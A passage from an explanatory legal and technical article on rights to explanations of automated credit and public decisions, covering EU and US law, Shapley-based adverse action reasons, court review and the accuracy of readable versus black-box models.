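Article 18(8) of the directive gives consumers a right to an explanation whenever the assessment involves automated processing. The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might avoid it by having an employee make a genuine decision with a score as one consideration. Under the directive, the lender owes the explanation, so it is well placed to explain the cut-off as well as the score. Consumers can also express their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The article does not specify a method or a standard of accuracy for the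 explanation, so a lender could try to satisfy it with any of the conflicting explanations described earlier.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Whether it covers credit scoring is disputed. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which suggests that Article 86 covers them. However, the article applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, and lenders can argue that the GDPR and the directive now do. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above 100,000 euros, so a mortgage applicant refused by an employee on the basis of a score could have a stronger case for using Article 86 than someone seeking a small consumer loan.

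Timing is another difficulty, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act to defer its duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for that change deferred the sections that classify systems as high-risk and impose duties on them, but not Article 86, which is in another chapter. Under that scheme, the right to an explanation would apply before the classification rules it depends on. An applicant could argue that the Act already lists credit scoring by name, while a lender could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

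The Commission has also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make fully automated lending easier to justify, and more refusals would be based on a score alone. Section 37a still refers to the existing Article 22.

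## Reasons for credit denials in United States law

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires creditors to explain refusals of credit, whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision. The duty also applies when a creditor closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the creditor must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

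The reasons a lender gives under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or say the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if inquiries are among them. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score rather than the lender's decision. American applicants are therefore entitled to both explanations, whereas in Germany SCHUFA and the banks could each refer applicants to the other.

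Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, lists the purposes that courts and a Senate report have given for this duty in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). They are to discourage discrimination, let applicants correct decisions based on wrong information, and help them learn how to improve their credit standing. These purposes can call for different reasons. For example, a notice that names two true and lawful factors may still be useless to an applicant who was refused because of an error in a third.

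### Factors actually scored

CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. The rule puts faithfulness before plausibility, because the lender must give the real reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

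This rule excludes some explanations based on conditional Shapley values, which can attribute a decision partly to an input that the formula ignores. A lender that cited the debt collector's notice from the earlier example would be naming a factor that its model did not score.

The comments are otherwise lenient. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". The comments set no fixed number of reasons but state that more than four are unlikely to help. They also don't require a particular method for selecting the reasons. They give two example methods, both of which select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Other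 methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either example.

Both examples assume a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. The loan model instead gives 4 points to the combination of short history and high utilisation, so the bank would have to treat the two as one factor. The approved applicants closest to the cut-off have a score of −0.5, a delinquency and many inquiries. Compared with them, the refused applicant is worse only on the joint factor, by 4 points. If each fact holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others, the refused applicant is 3 points worse than average on the joint factor, 1.5 on delinquency and 1.25 on inquiries. The joint factor makes the largest difference in both comparisons.

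### What the CFPB said about complex models

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that the duty to give reasons for a credit denial applies whatever technology a lender uses, and that a lender cannot defend itself by saying its model is too complex for it to identify the reasons accurately. In an endnote, it added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

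In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that they could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if it did not contain the true reason. For example, a lender whose model marked down an applicant's profession could not safely tick a box about insufficient income. Much of this was already in the regulation, whose appendix warns lenders against checking the closest available reason.

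The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, and Shanklin and colleagues report that both circulars were among them. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, because the CFPB is still reviewing the documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* adds that the CFPB did not question any document's content or conclusions in the withdrawal notice.

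The statute, the regulation and the official comments remain in force, so lenders must still give accurate reasons for denials. But the clearest official statement about post-hoc approximations is gone. A court could still interpret the words "accurately describe" to reach the same result, but an applicant would now have to argue for it without the CFPB's support.

A CFPB rule amending Regulation B, published on 22 April 2026, has been in effect since 21 July. It does not change the requirements for adverse action notices, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists among the parts left untouched. Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B* (2026) lists amendments to the sections on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, plus a technical correction elsewhere. The NCLC article also reports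 a lawsuit seeking to set the rule aside.

The rule limits what an applicant can do with a notice. Regulation B used to recognise claims against neutral-looking criteria that fell more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. It now rejects such claims, although it still prohibits deliberately using a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic. An applicant who learns that a short credit history counted against them might once have argued that this criterion burdened young people unfairly. The applicant would now have to show that the lender intended this burden, and a list of factors provides little evidence of intent. NCLC points out that the Fair Housing Act and some state laws still allow claims based on effects.

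### A bank's procedure for choosing the reasons

Choosing reasons is simple for an additive model, because each factor has its own contribution. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for models with interactions. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

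1. Group closely related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand.
2. Choose a reference profile that the bank would approve.
3. Divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference among the factors, using Shapley values with that single profile as the baseline.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

For K factors, the calculation requires the model's output for 2ᴷ mixtures of the two profiles. Nair and colleagues consider the total for 20 factors, about a million, manageable.

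They demonstrated the procedure on simulated credit card data for 50,000 customers, with ten inputs per customer. Their model was a neural network constrained so that, for example, more late accounts could never lower the predicted risk. They argue that a model without such constraints cannot yield reasonable explanations. The constraints did not reduce accuracy in this case, since the network ranked new customers by risk slightly better than an unconstrained one.

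One declined applicant had a default probability of 86%. When the inputs were kept separate, the number of accounts at least 30 days late (31%) and the total amount past due (29%) had the largest shares, so a two-reason notice would have reported essentially the same problem twice. After grouping, the delinquency measures together had a share of 76% and the age of the applicant's credit had 30%, so credit age would also appear on the notice. The other factors had low shares, including a negative one for balances.

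*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that when inputs are grouped, a large share for the card-related group does not show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. An applicant who wants to find an error needs to know which.

The reference profile in the demonstration was also far from the cut-off. Its default probability was 1.6%, while the bank would have approved anyone up to 25%. Another declined applicant, at 29.4%, missed approval by only 0.22 on the log-odds scale, but the procedure divided up the full difference of 3.24 between that applicant and the reference profile. More than nine tenths of that difference therefore separated a barely acceptable applicant from an excellent one. Nair and colleagues allow other reference profiles, including the nearest point on the boundary. They caution that this point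 depends on an estimated boundary and varies between applicants, which could make the bank's explanations hard to justify to several customers at once.

### The notice for the refused loan applicant

Suppose the bank applies this procedure to the loan model, using the all-clear profile as the reference and treating each fact as a separate factor. The shares are then the same Shapley values as before, and a notice with two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. The table compares this result with other ways of selecting reasons.

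| Method | History and utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues, all-clear reference, four factors | 2 each | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| The same, with history and utilisation grouped | 4 together | 3 | 2.5 | History with utilisation, delinquency |
| Official comments, against applicants who just passed | 4 together | 0 | 0 | History with utilisation |
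| Official comments, against all applicants | 3 together | 1.5 | 1.25 | History with utilisation, delinquency |

Grouping history and utilisation would put them first, but the procedure gives the bank no obvious reason to group them. Nair and colleagues group inputs that are strongly correlated and measure the same thing, and they treat credit age and utilisation as separate factors in their example.

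Moving the reference closer to the cut-off also changes the notice. If the reference is an approved applicant with only a delinquency and many inquiries, the notice lists history and utilisation as the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the cut-off, and the first example method in the comments supports them. But if the reference is an applicant with only a short history and high utilisation, whom the bank would also approve, the notice again lists the delinquency and the inquiries.

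### Whether the notice is accurate

The bank can reasonably defend the notice that names the delinquency and the inquiries. Both facts were true, the model scored both, and both raised the applicant's risk score. A published method that avoids counting the joint penalty twice also assigns them the largest shares of the gap. The notice's implied advice works if the applicant can follow all of it, since clearing both the delinquency and the inquiries secures the loan.

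But correcting the history or the utilisation alone reverses the refusal, while correcting either named fact alone does not. The history, the utilisation or both were therefore probably principal reasons, and the comments forbid omitting a principal reason.

A misleading notice can make an error in the credit file harder to find. Suppose a card company reported the wrong limit, so the applicant's utilisation appears high when it is really low. The applicant should have received the loan, but the notice cites two other entries, both correct. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bank to disclose that it used a credit report, which gives the applicant a general reason to look at the report, but the notice gives no reason to check the utilisation entry.

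Splitting joint effects can also prevent notices from deterring discrimination. If U recorded whether the applicant received public assistance, which ECOA forbids lenders to hold against anyone, the model would penalise a short history only for people on assistance. The arithmetic would be the same, so the illegal factor would receive 2 points and a two-reason notice would omit it.

Ranking facts by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix these examples, but it would fail in the earlier variant of the loan model, where either a short history or high utilisation is enough to trigger the penalty.

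The disagreement is over whether a "principal reason" is a fact that accounts for a large share of the gap or a fact on which the refusal depended. The regulation does not define the term, but the case against the two-reason notice seems stronger, because both example methods in the comments rank history and utilisation first once the bank treats them as one factor. A bank that relied on the all-clear profile would find it hard to call its results substantially similar to those of the example methods.

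For this applicant, the bank could avoid the problem by naming all four facts, which the comments allow. It could also say that utilisation counted only because the history was short. A model with hundreds of inputs may have more than four facts worth naming, and then the method for choosing among them matters again.

Validating the calculation, as the CFPB demanded in 2022, would not resolve the question either. The bank could confirm that the shares add up to the full gap, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* emphasises that an exact sum does not show that the reference profile was appropriate.

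### Colorado's disclosure law

State law can add duties that ECOA lacks and extend them beyond credit. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's broader AI Act of 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a pending legal challenge by the company xAI could delay the new law.

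The statute covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services, with exemptions for some insurers and health-care organisations. It applies when an automated tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. An organisation cannot avoid it merely by having an employee make the final decision.

The organisation must announce its use of such a tool beforehand. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe in plain language the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain how to request more information, including the tool's name, its developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. People can then ask how to correct inaccurate data, though the right of correction does not cover predictions or scores. They can also request a human review "to the extent commercially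 reasonable".

None of these provisions expressly requires disclosure of the principal reasons for the decision. A rejected job applicant may learn that a tool ranked them using their employment history without learning what in that history counted against them. The statute does require the human reviewer to have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the tool's output, so the reviewer is entitled to a fuller explanation than the person affected. The attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by 1 January 2027, and these could require more detail about the tool's role.

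Lenders can send one letter if their federal adverse action notice also meets Colorado's requirements. An ordinary list of reasons would not meet them, because it omits the tool's role and the applicant's rights under the statute. The added information could help the applicant with the wrong utilisation record. Learning that the tool used card balances and limits would give that applicant a reason to check them, even if the stated reasons are the delinquency and the inquiries.

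An organisation may withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the person it has done so. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, so an applicant who receives an inadequate explanation cannot sue under the statute. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a curable violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

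## How an unreliable explanation affects review by a court

A private bank can choose any lawful lending criteria, but a public authority must stay within its statutory powers, and people can ask a court to check that it did. Suppose a public loan fund uses the loan model and refuses the applicant with all four adverse facts. In its letter, the fund names the delinquency and the inquiries, which have the largest Shapley values against the all-clear profile. The applicant takes the fund to court.

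### What a court looks for in the reasons

A reviewing court normally asks whether the fund considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones and applied the law correctly, rather than deciding again whether the applicant should get the loan. Its main evidence is the fund's stated reasons. American courts expect an agency to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", a test that *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks) takes from a 1983 Supreme Court decision. *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (Sarid and Ben-Zvi) points out that a court can also find a decision arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

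English law has no general duty to give reasons, but it requires them where a court could not otherwise scrutinise the decision. According to *Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (Wang, 2026), an authority in China that refuses a licence must explain why and tell the applicant how to challenge the refusal.

Another American rule, from the 1943 case *SEC v. Chenery*, lets a court uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, so the agency's lawyers cannot defend the decision with a better reason they think of later. In practice, the rule may not exclude post-hoc explanations. The fund's software can produce the letter a second after the refusal, so the reasons are on file from the start, but they can still misdescribe how the model reached its score.

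### The cause of an output and the justification for a decision

Sarid and Ben-Zvi distinguish between what causes an action, what motivates it and what justifies it. For example, a person who can't digest milk refuses cake, wrongly believing it contains milk. The belief is the motivating reason, but nothing justifies the refusal, because the cake is harmless. A causal account would describe what happened in the person's brain. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that courts care about motivating reasons and have little use for causal accounts.

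A feature attribution is, at best, part of a causal account. It can show that a fact raised the score, but not why the law allows the fund to count that fact. Under Danish law, for example, a parent who cares at home for a seriously ill child can claim compensation for lost earnings. If the municipality refuses, the parent needs to know why the illness does not count as serious under the statute. Neither a list of the model's weights nor a scan of the caseworker's brain would explain that. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the legal duty to explain as separate from technical transparency.

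*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* reaches a similar conclusion using a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a decision and how they defend it. It argues that a refused borrower needs the defence, which consists of the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them. It compares a bank that uses a score to a Polish judge who hears an expert. The judge may follow the expert's opinion but must give reasons for the judgment rather than simply report that the expert decided.

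This is convincing about the form an explanation should take, but a justification can be legally sound and still have nothing to do with why the fund refused. Some scholars find that acceptable. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, discuss Gillian Hadfield's view that a bank may give any legitimate reason consistent with the data, such as a low income, whether or not it caused the refusal.

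One reply to Hadfield's view uses an example of two pilots, one flying behind the other. The pilot in front slows down because of thick cloud but says it was because the gap between the planes had grown too large. Both are good reasons to slow down, but the pilot behind won't expect the front plane to slow down the next time they meet thick cloud, and the planes may collide. A false explanation can similarly mislead refused applicants who want to know what to change. Hadfield's view suits a court that only wants to know whether a decision is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with *Chenery*, which requires the court to judge a decision on the grounds the agency actually used.

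### How a wrong reason affects a case

The applicant's lawyer will challenge the reasons in the letter. Suppose the file contains both errors from the earlier examples, a false delinquency and a wrong card limit that makes utilisation look high. The lawyer finds the first error because the letter mentions the delinquency, but has no reason to look for the second.

The court agrees that the fund relied on a false fact and then asks whether the error mattered. American courts must consider whether an error did any harm, and English courts must usually refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same. The fund runs the file again without the delinquency and still refuses the applicant. The applicant can therefore lose the case even though the file contains another error that would have won it.

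Babic and Cohen describe the same misdirection in a story about a prisoner who asks a judge's clerk why the judge denied parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and gives the missing diploma as the reason. The pattern fits the decisions, but the judge may never have thought about diplomas. A campaign group challenging the judge's practice could waste its time attacking a rule that does not exist.

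The letter also makes the fund's case easier to defend. Few judges would object to a lender that counts a past delinquency. A rule that penalises high card use only in people with short credit histories may be sensible, but the fund would have more trouble justifying it. Because the letter does not mention this rule, the fund may never have to defend it.

The judge has a file that looks complete, with the application, the score and a ranked list of contributions that add up exactly to the 9.5-point gap. American courts do not usually look beyond such a record without strong evidence of bad faith. In 2019, for example, the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. But a rule designed to catch pretexts is of little use when a fund runs standard software in good faith and is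 mistaken about how the model works.

Babic and Cohen call the promise of explainable AI a "bait and switch" because people ask for the actual reasons and get an approximation that fits their case. The criticism has less force against a true counterfactual. Here, a letter stating that low utilisation would have secured the loan would have led the lawyer directly to the error that mattered.

### Proving discrimination

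A claimant who suspects discrimination faces a further difficulty, because the evidence usually lies in how the fund treats other people. In EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on a prohibited ground, such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The claimant only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination (a prima facie case). The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate.

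In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) examine whether post-hoc explanations can supply these facts. They conclude that the methods are often useful but cannot guarantee the insights they generate, so nobody should rely on them alone to ensure fair outcomes. In a summary of the article, El-Sharif (2022) gives two main reasons: the explanations are approximations and can be unstable, and the methods are not designed to compare outcomes between groups, a comparison that discrimination law requires.

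In the loan model, suppose that 60% of applicants from an ethnic minority have a short credit history, compared with 20% of other applicants, and that each of the other three adverse facts independently applies to half of each group. The fund then refuses 22.5% of minority applicants and 7.5% of the others. This threefold difference would be good initial evidence for a claim of indirect discrimination, but the applicant could not learn of it from the letter, which does not mention the short credit history that causes the whole difference.

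A counterfactual that changes only a person's race can expose direct discrimination. But an attribution of zero for race proves little if the model never receives race as an input. A court should therefore be more willing to accept a post-hoc explanation as a sign of discrimination than as proof of its absence.

A plausible explanation can leave a claimant worse off than no explanation. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that where an employer's pay system is completely opaque and a female worker shows that women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it added that a refusal to disclose any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. A fund that sends every applicant a list of reasons no longer looks opaque, so a claimant would find it harder to rely on either decision.

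### Are human reasons any better?

Officials and judges also explain their decisions after the fact, and they may not know why they decided as they did. Some scholars conclude that the law should not hold a model to a higher standard than a person. Olsen and colleagues would keep the existing legal standard for both and propose an "administrative Turing test", in which an authority may use algorithmic decisions only if a person cannot readily tell them from decisions made by humans.

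Sarid and Ben-Zvi reject the comparison. They accept that nobody can trace a decision through the brain, but argue that a court only asks which considerations the official acted on, and an official can normally answer that. Babic and Cohen concede that people often rationalise, and that an appeal court that takes a trial judge's stated reasons at face value may miss a judge who is secretly racist. They think the law tolerates this only because it cannot demand the impossible from people, whereas developers can build models whose actual reasons anyone can read. They accept that these models are sometimes less accurate.

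The comparison with humans is a good reason not to treat human reasons as the ideal, but it doesn't justify accepting an unfaithful explanation. A Turing test of the kind Olsen and colleagues suggest would only measure whether the reasons look like an official's, so a plausible but spurious explanation could easily pass. Danish law, on which they build, requires reasons to be true as well as adequate. A court can also hold an official to a stated reason in the next case, whereas LIME fits a new linear model for every applicant and nothing makes those models consistent.

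The problem would be smaller if an official read the whole file, reached an independent view and used the score as one consideration among several, because the official's reasons would then be the actual reasons for the decision. If the official would have followed the score anyway, those reasons might be better written than the letter but would explain the decision no better.

### What judges could demand

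Deeks wants judges to demand explanations and to develop, case by case, law on what counts as an adequate one. An agency might have to disclose the type of data and model it used, the error rate and possibly how the model reached its prediction. Deeks suggests that a court could defer less to an agency that bought its black box from a private company, since the expertise is not the agency's own. Others whom Deeks cites expect less change, because American courts already defer to agencies on complex technical predictions. On that view, an agency need only show that the model works as intended and serves a justified aim.

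An advantage of the case-by-case approach is that a judge can ask for one kind of explanation in a sentencing hearing and another in a dispute about pollution forecasts. But judges would learn mainly from the explanations the parties give them. Unless someone tests those explanations against the model, the resulting case law could favour methods that produce convincing text, even if it is inaccurate.

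Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* focuses on the design of the system rather than the individual decision. Choosing a model resembles making a rule, and the people who choose it can explain a great deal, including its purpose, its data and how they tested it. Strandburg thinks this information can serve many of the purposes that reasons serve when an agency makes rules, but it can't easily show whether the model will behave sensibly in unusual cases. Opacity also makes it harder for data scientists and subject experts to work together, so an expert on small-business lending might never learn about the penalty for combining a short history with high card use.

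Information about a model's design is not enough for a refused applicant. Sarid and Ben-Zvi imagine an official who denies a benefit and, when asked why, explains only how she got her job and what she does to avoid bias. Her answer may be true and useful, but the claimant still does not know why the benefit was denied. They argue that an authority's use of a black-box model has a drawback, which greater accuracy may sometimes outweigh, and that a statute should expressly authorise it.

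EU law has not settled the matter. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* finds that the existing duty of EU bodies to give reasons is a useful starting point but leaves several questions open, which neither data protection law nor the AI Act, then a draft, answered. Lancos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, still describes the EU rules as fragmented. Grozdanovski (2024) defends post-hoc explanations more strongly than most, arguing that people who sue over harm caused by AI cannot get a fair trial without them. That is a strong argument for giving claimants access to evidence about the model, but an unfaithful explanation would not put them on an equal footing with the developer.

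### What courts did without an adequate explanation

Courts have responded very differently to scores that nobody could explain. A Wisconsin judge cited a high COMPAS score when sending Eric Loomis to prison, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because he could check the facts that went into the score and the judge had given other, independent reasons. It required future reports to warn judges about the score's limits, including that its owner keeps the weighting secret.

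The court's reasoning is weak because it relies on independent reasons for the sentence. A judge can nearly always find such reasons in a criminal file, and their existence does not show that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The court accepted a good justification without finding out how much the score had influenced the sentence.

The Houston school district rated its teachers with a secret statistical formula owned by the company SAS and used the ratings in decisions about dismissal. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim that this denied them a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

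In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing fraud. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret. The court held that the legislation violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could verify how the system worked or whether it discriminated against people in poorer areas. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* notes that the EU's Court of Justice, in a 2022 case about screening airline passengers (C-817/19), recognised that people may lose their right to an effective remedy if nobody can trace why a system produced its result.

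In Houston and The Hague, the claimants won because the gap in the evidence was obvious. It is unclear whether they would have won if the authorities had disclosed SHAP values for each person. The Houston claim should still have survived, because teachers could not have used those values to recalculate their scores, but a less careful court might have concluded that the teachers had received an explanation.

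### Explanations as expert evidence

When a party calls an expert to explain a model, American federal courts apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the party to show that the expert's method is more likely than not reliable. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, a judge can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it and generally accept it, whether standards govern its use, and what its known or potential error rate is.

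LIME and SHAP would do well on the factors of publication and widespread use. Their error rate is harder to state, because it depends on what counts as an error. An expert can measure how often a simplified model disagrees with the original, but a model that always agrees can still give the wrong reasons. The rival additive formula described earlier reproduces all 16 of the fund's possible decisions, so its error rate by that measure is zero, but it misses the interaction between history and utilisation. For Shapley values, an expert can report the sampling error of the calculation, but no such figure covers the choice of reference profile.

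A judge can admit evidence from a method without a known error rate, because the Supreme Court has said that the *Daubert* factors are flexible. The judge might admit all of the evidence and leave the other side to expose its weaknesses in cross-examination, or admit only part of it. An expert who has rerun the file can reliably testify that low utilisation would have reversed the refusal. Testimony that the delinquency "contributed 32%" of the refusal (3 of the 9.5 points) deserves much more suspicion, because that figure depends on conventions the expert chose.

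The reliability test that trial judges apply to expert testimony does not apply to many of the most important decisions. A court reviewing an agency's decision usually relies on the agency's own record and does not hear experts, and the federal rules of evidence on expert testimony do not apply at sentencing. An agency's file or a sentencing report can therefore include an explanation that a trial judge might exclude, without anyone having to show that it is reliable.

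### Appeals that nobody brings

Courts can only correct decisions that people challenge, and explanations affect whether they do. Delsignore and Ramajoli (2021), in *The 'Weakening' of the Duty to Give Reasons in Italy*, observe that reasons help people accept an authority's point of view and help courts review it. An experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin suggests how large this effect could be. ResponseSource publicised the experiment in November 2026 in *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

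The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and others read none. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
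| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The ruling was imaginary, so participants had no model or case file against which to check the explanation, and their trust cannot have risen because of evidence that it was true. The general description of the AI reduced participants' intention to appeal almost as much as the explanation of the specific recommendation did, although it contained nothing about their own case. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to a feeling of being treated with respect.

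These results give a court or an authority reason to be careful about treating satisfaction as a measure of an explanation's quality. They do not prove that a false explanation works as well as a true one, because people with a real case might notice a mistake about themselves, and intending to appeal is different from appealing. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two values in letting people contest decisions: correcting errors and respecting the person. An unfaithful explanation can make people feel respected while leading them to drop an appeal they would have won. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need to give some participants a true explanation and others a false one, then compare how many in each group pursue a justified appeal.

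## What a reviewer can rely on instead

A court, regulator or caseworker who cannot rely on an explanation still has to judge the decision. They can insist on a model that people can read, test what the system decides, check the records behind it, or have a person decide the case again.

### Models short enough to read

The loan model would fit on a printed card. Doubling its points gets rid of the fractions:

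| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Short history together with high utilisation | 8 |
| Past delinquency | 6 |
| Many recent inquiries | 5 |
| **The bank refuses at** | **13 or more** |

The refused applicant has 19 points. Anyone with the card can see that lower utilisation would reduce the total to 11 and secure the loan, while removing the delinquency would reduce it to 13, which would still mean refusal. The card also gives the decision for every other applicant, and using it doesn't require choosing a reference profile.

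Rudin wants developers to use models like this for high-stakes decisions. One of her examples is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which has 137 questionnaire variables. Mistakes are also more likely in a long questionnaire. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about three quarters of defendants will have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 0.75).

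A learning algorithm found the rules by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. Finding the best short rule list is computationally hard. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models short took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that such models also need more expert effort, but considers a flawed decision worse than the extra effort.

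### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful variables. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and correcting the data improved the predictions much more.

Recent benchmarks partly support her. Most report the AUC, which for credit is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 credit datasets. Logistic regression scored 3.5 points (hundredths of AUC) below CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and about 5 points below the winner, TabPFN-3, a neural network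 trained in advance on other tables. A 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, summarised in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), found a similar gain of 3 to 5 points for methods that combine many models.

But logistic regression is only one kind of readable model. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) gives each input its own curve and can add small tables for pairs of inputs, so it could represent the loan model exactly. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, found that an EBM slightly beat XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, on Lending Club loans, although they had not tuned the models extensively. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, found almost no gap on 24 real datasets from credit, health and other fields.

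| Data | Readable model | AUC | Black-box model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 credit datasets | Logistic regression | 0.715 | TabPFN-3 | 0.764 |
| Lending Club loans | EBM | 0.674 | XGBoost | 0.669 |
| 24 datasets from several fields | EBM | 0.908 | LightGBM (many trees) | 0.909 |

Baesens and colleagues did not include EBMs, so the performance gap they found may overstate how much is lost by using a readable model. Performance can vary greatly among readable models. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 for a decision tree and 0.97 for XGBoost.

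An EBM's readability is also debatable. Krishnamoorthy's EBMs had an average of 2,278 table cells on the real datasets. A reviewer can look up any cell but could hardly keep the whole model in mind. Models with about 135 rules or terms were about 17 times smaller and had an AUC of about 0.90, roughly one point lower than the EBMs.

Simplifying a model carelessly can make it perform much worse. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with an equation that predicted loan defaults from 42 inputs. Cutting it to seven inputs lowered its performance only from 0.886 to 0.885, on a measure where guessing scores about 0.10. When they turned the seven inputs into a scorecard, which assigns points to yes-or-no conditions, performance fell to 0.329. They had set most cut-offs at the median instead of looking for the best ones, so a well-designed scorecard could do much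 better. Still, a bank that converts an existing model into a scorecard has to test the scorecard again.

### Readable models can still be wrong

A readable model can use inputs that are themselves opaque. In the Lending Club study, the applicant's FICO score was one of the top two inputs in every model. FICO scores come from another company's proprietary formula, so an applicant could see how much a low score counted against them without learning why it was low.

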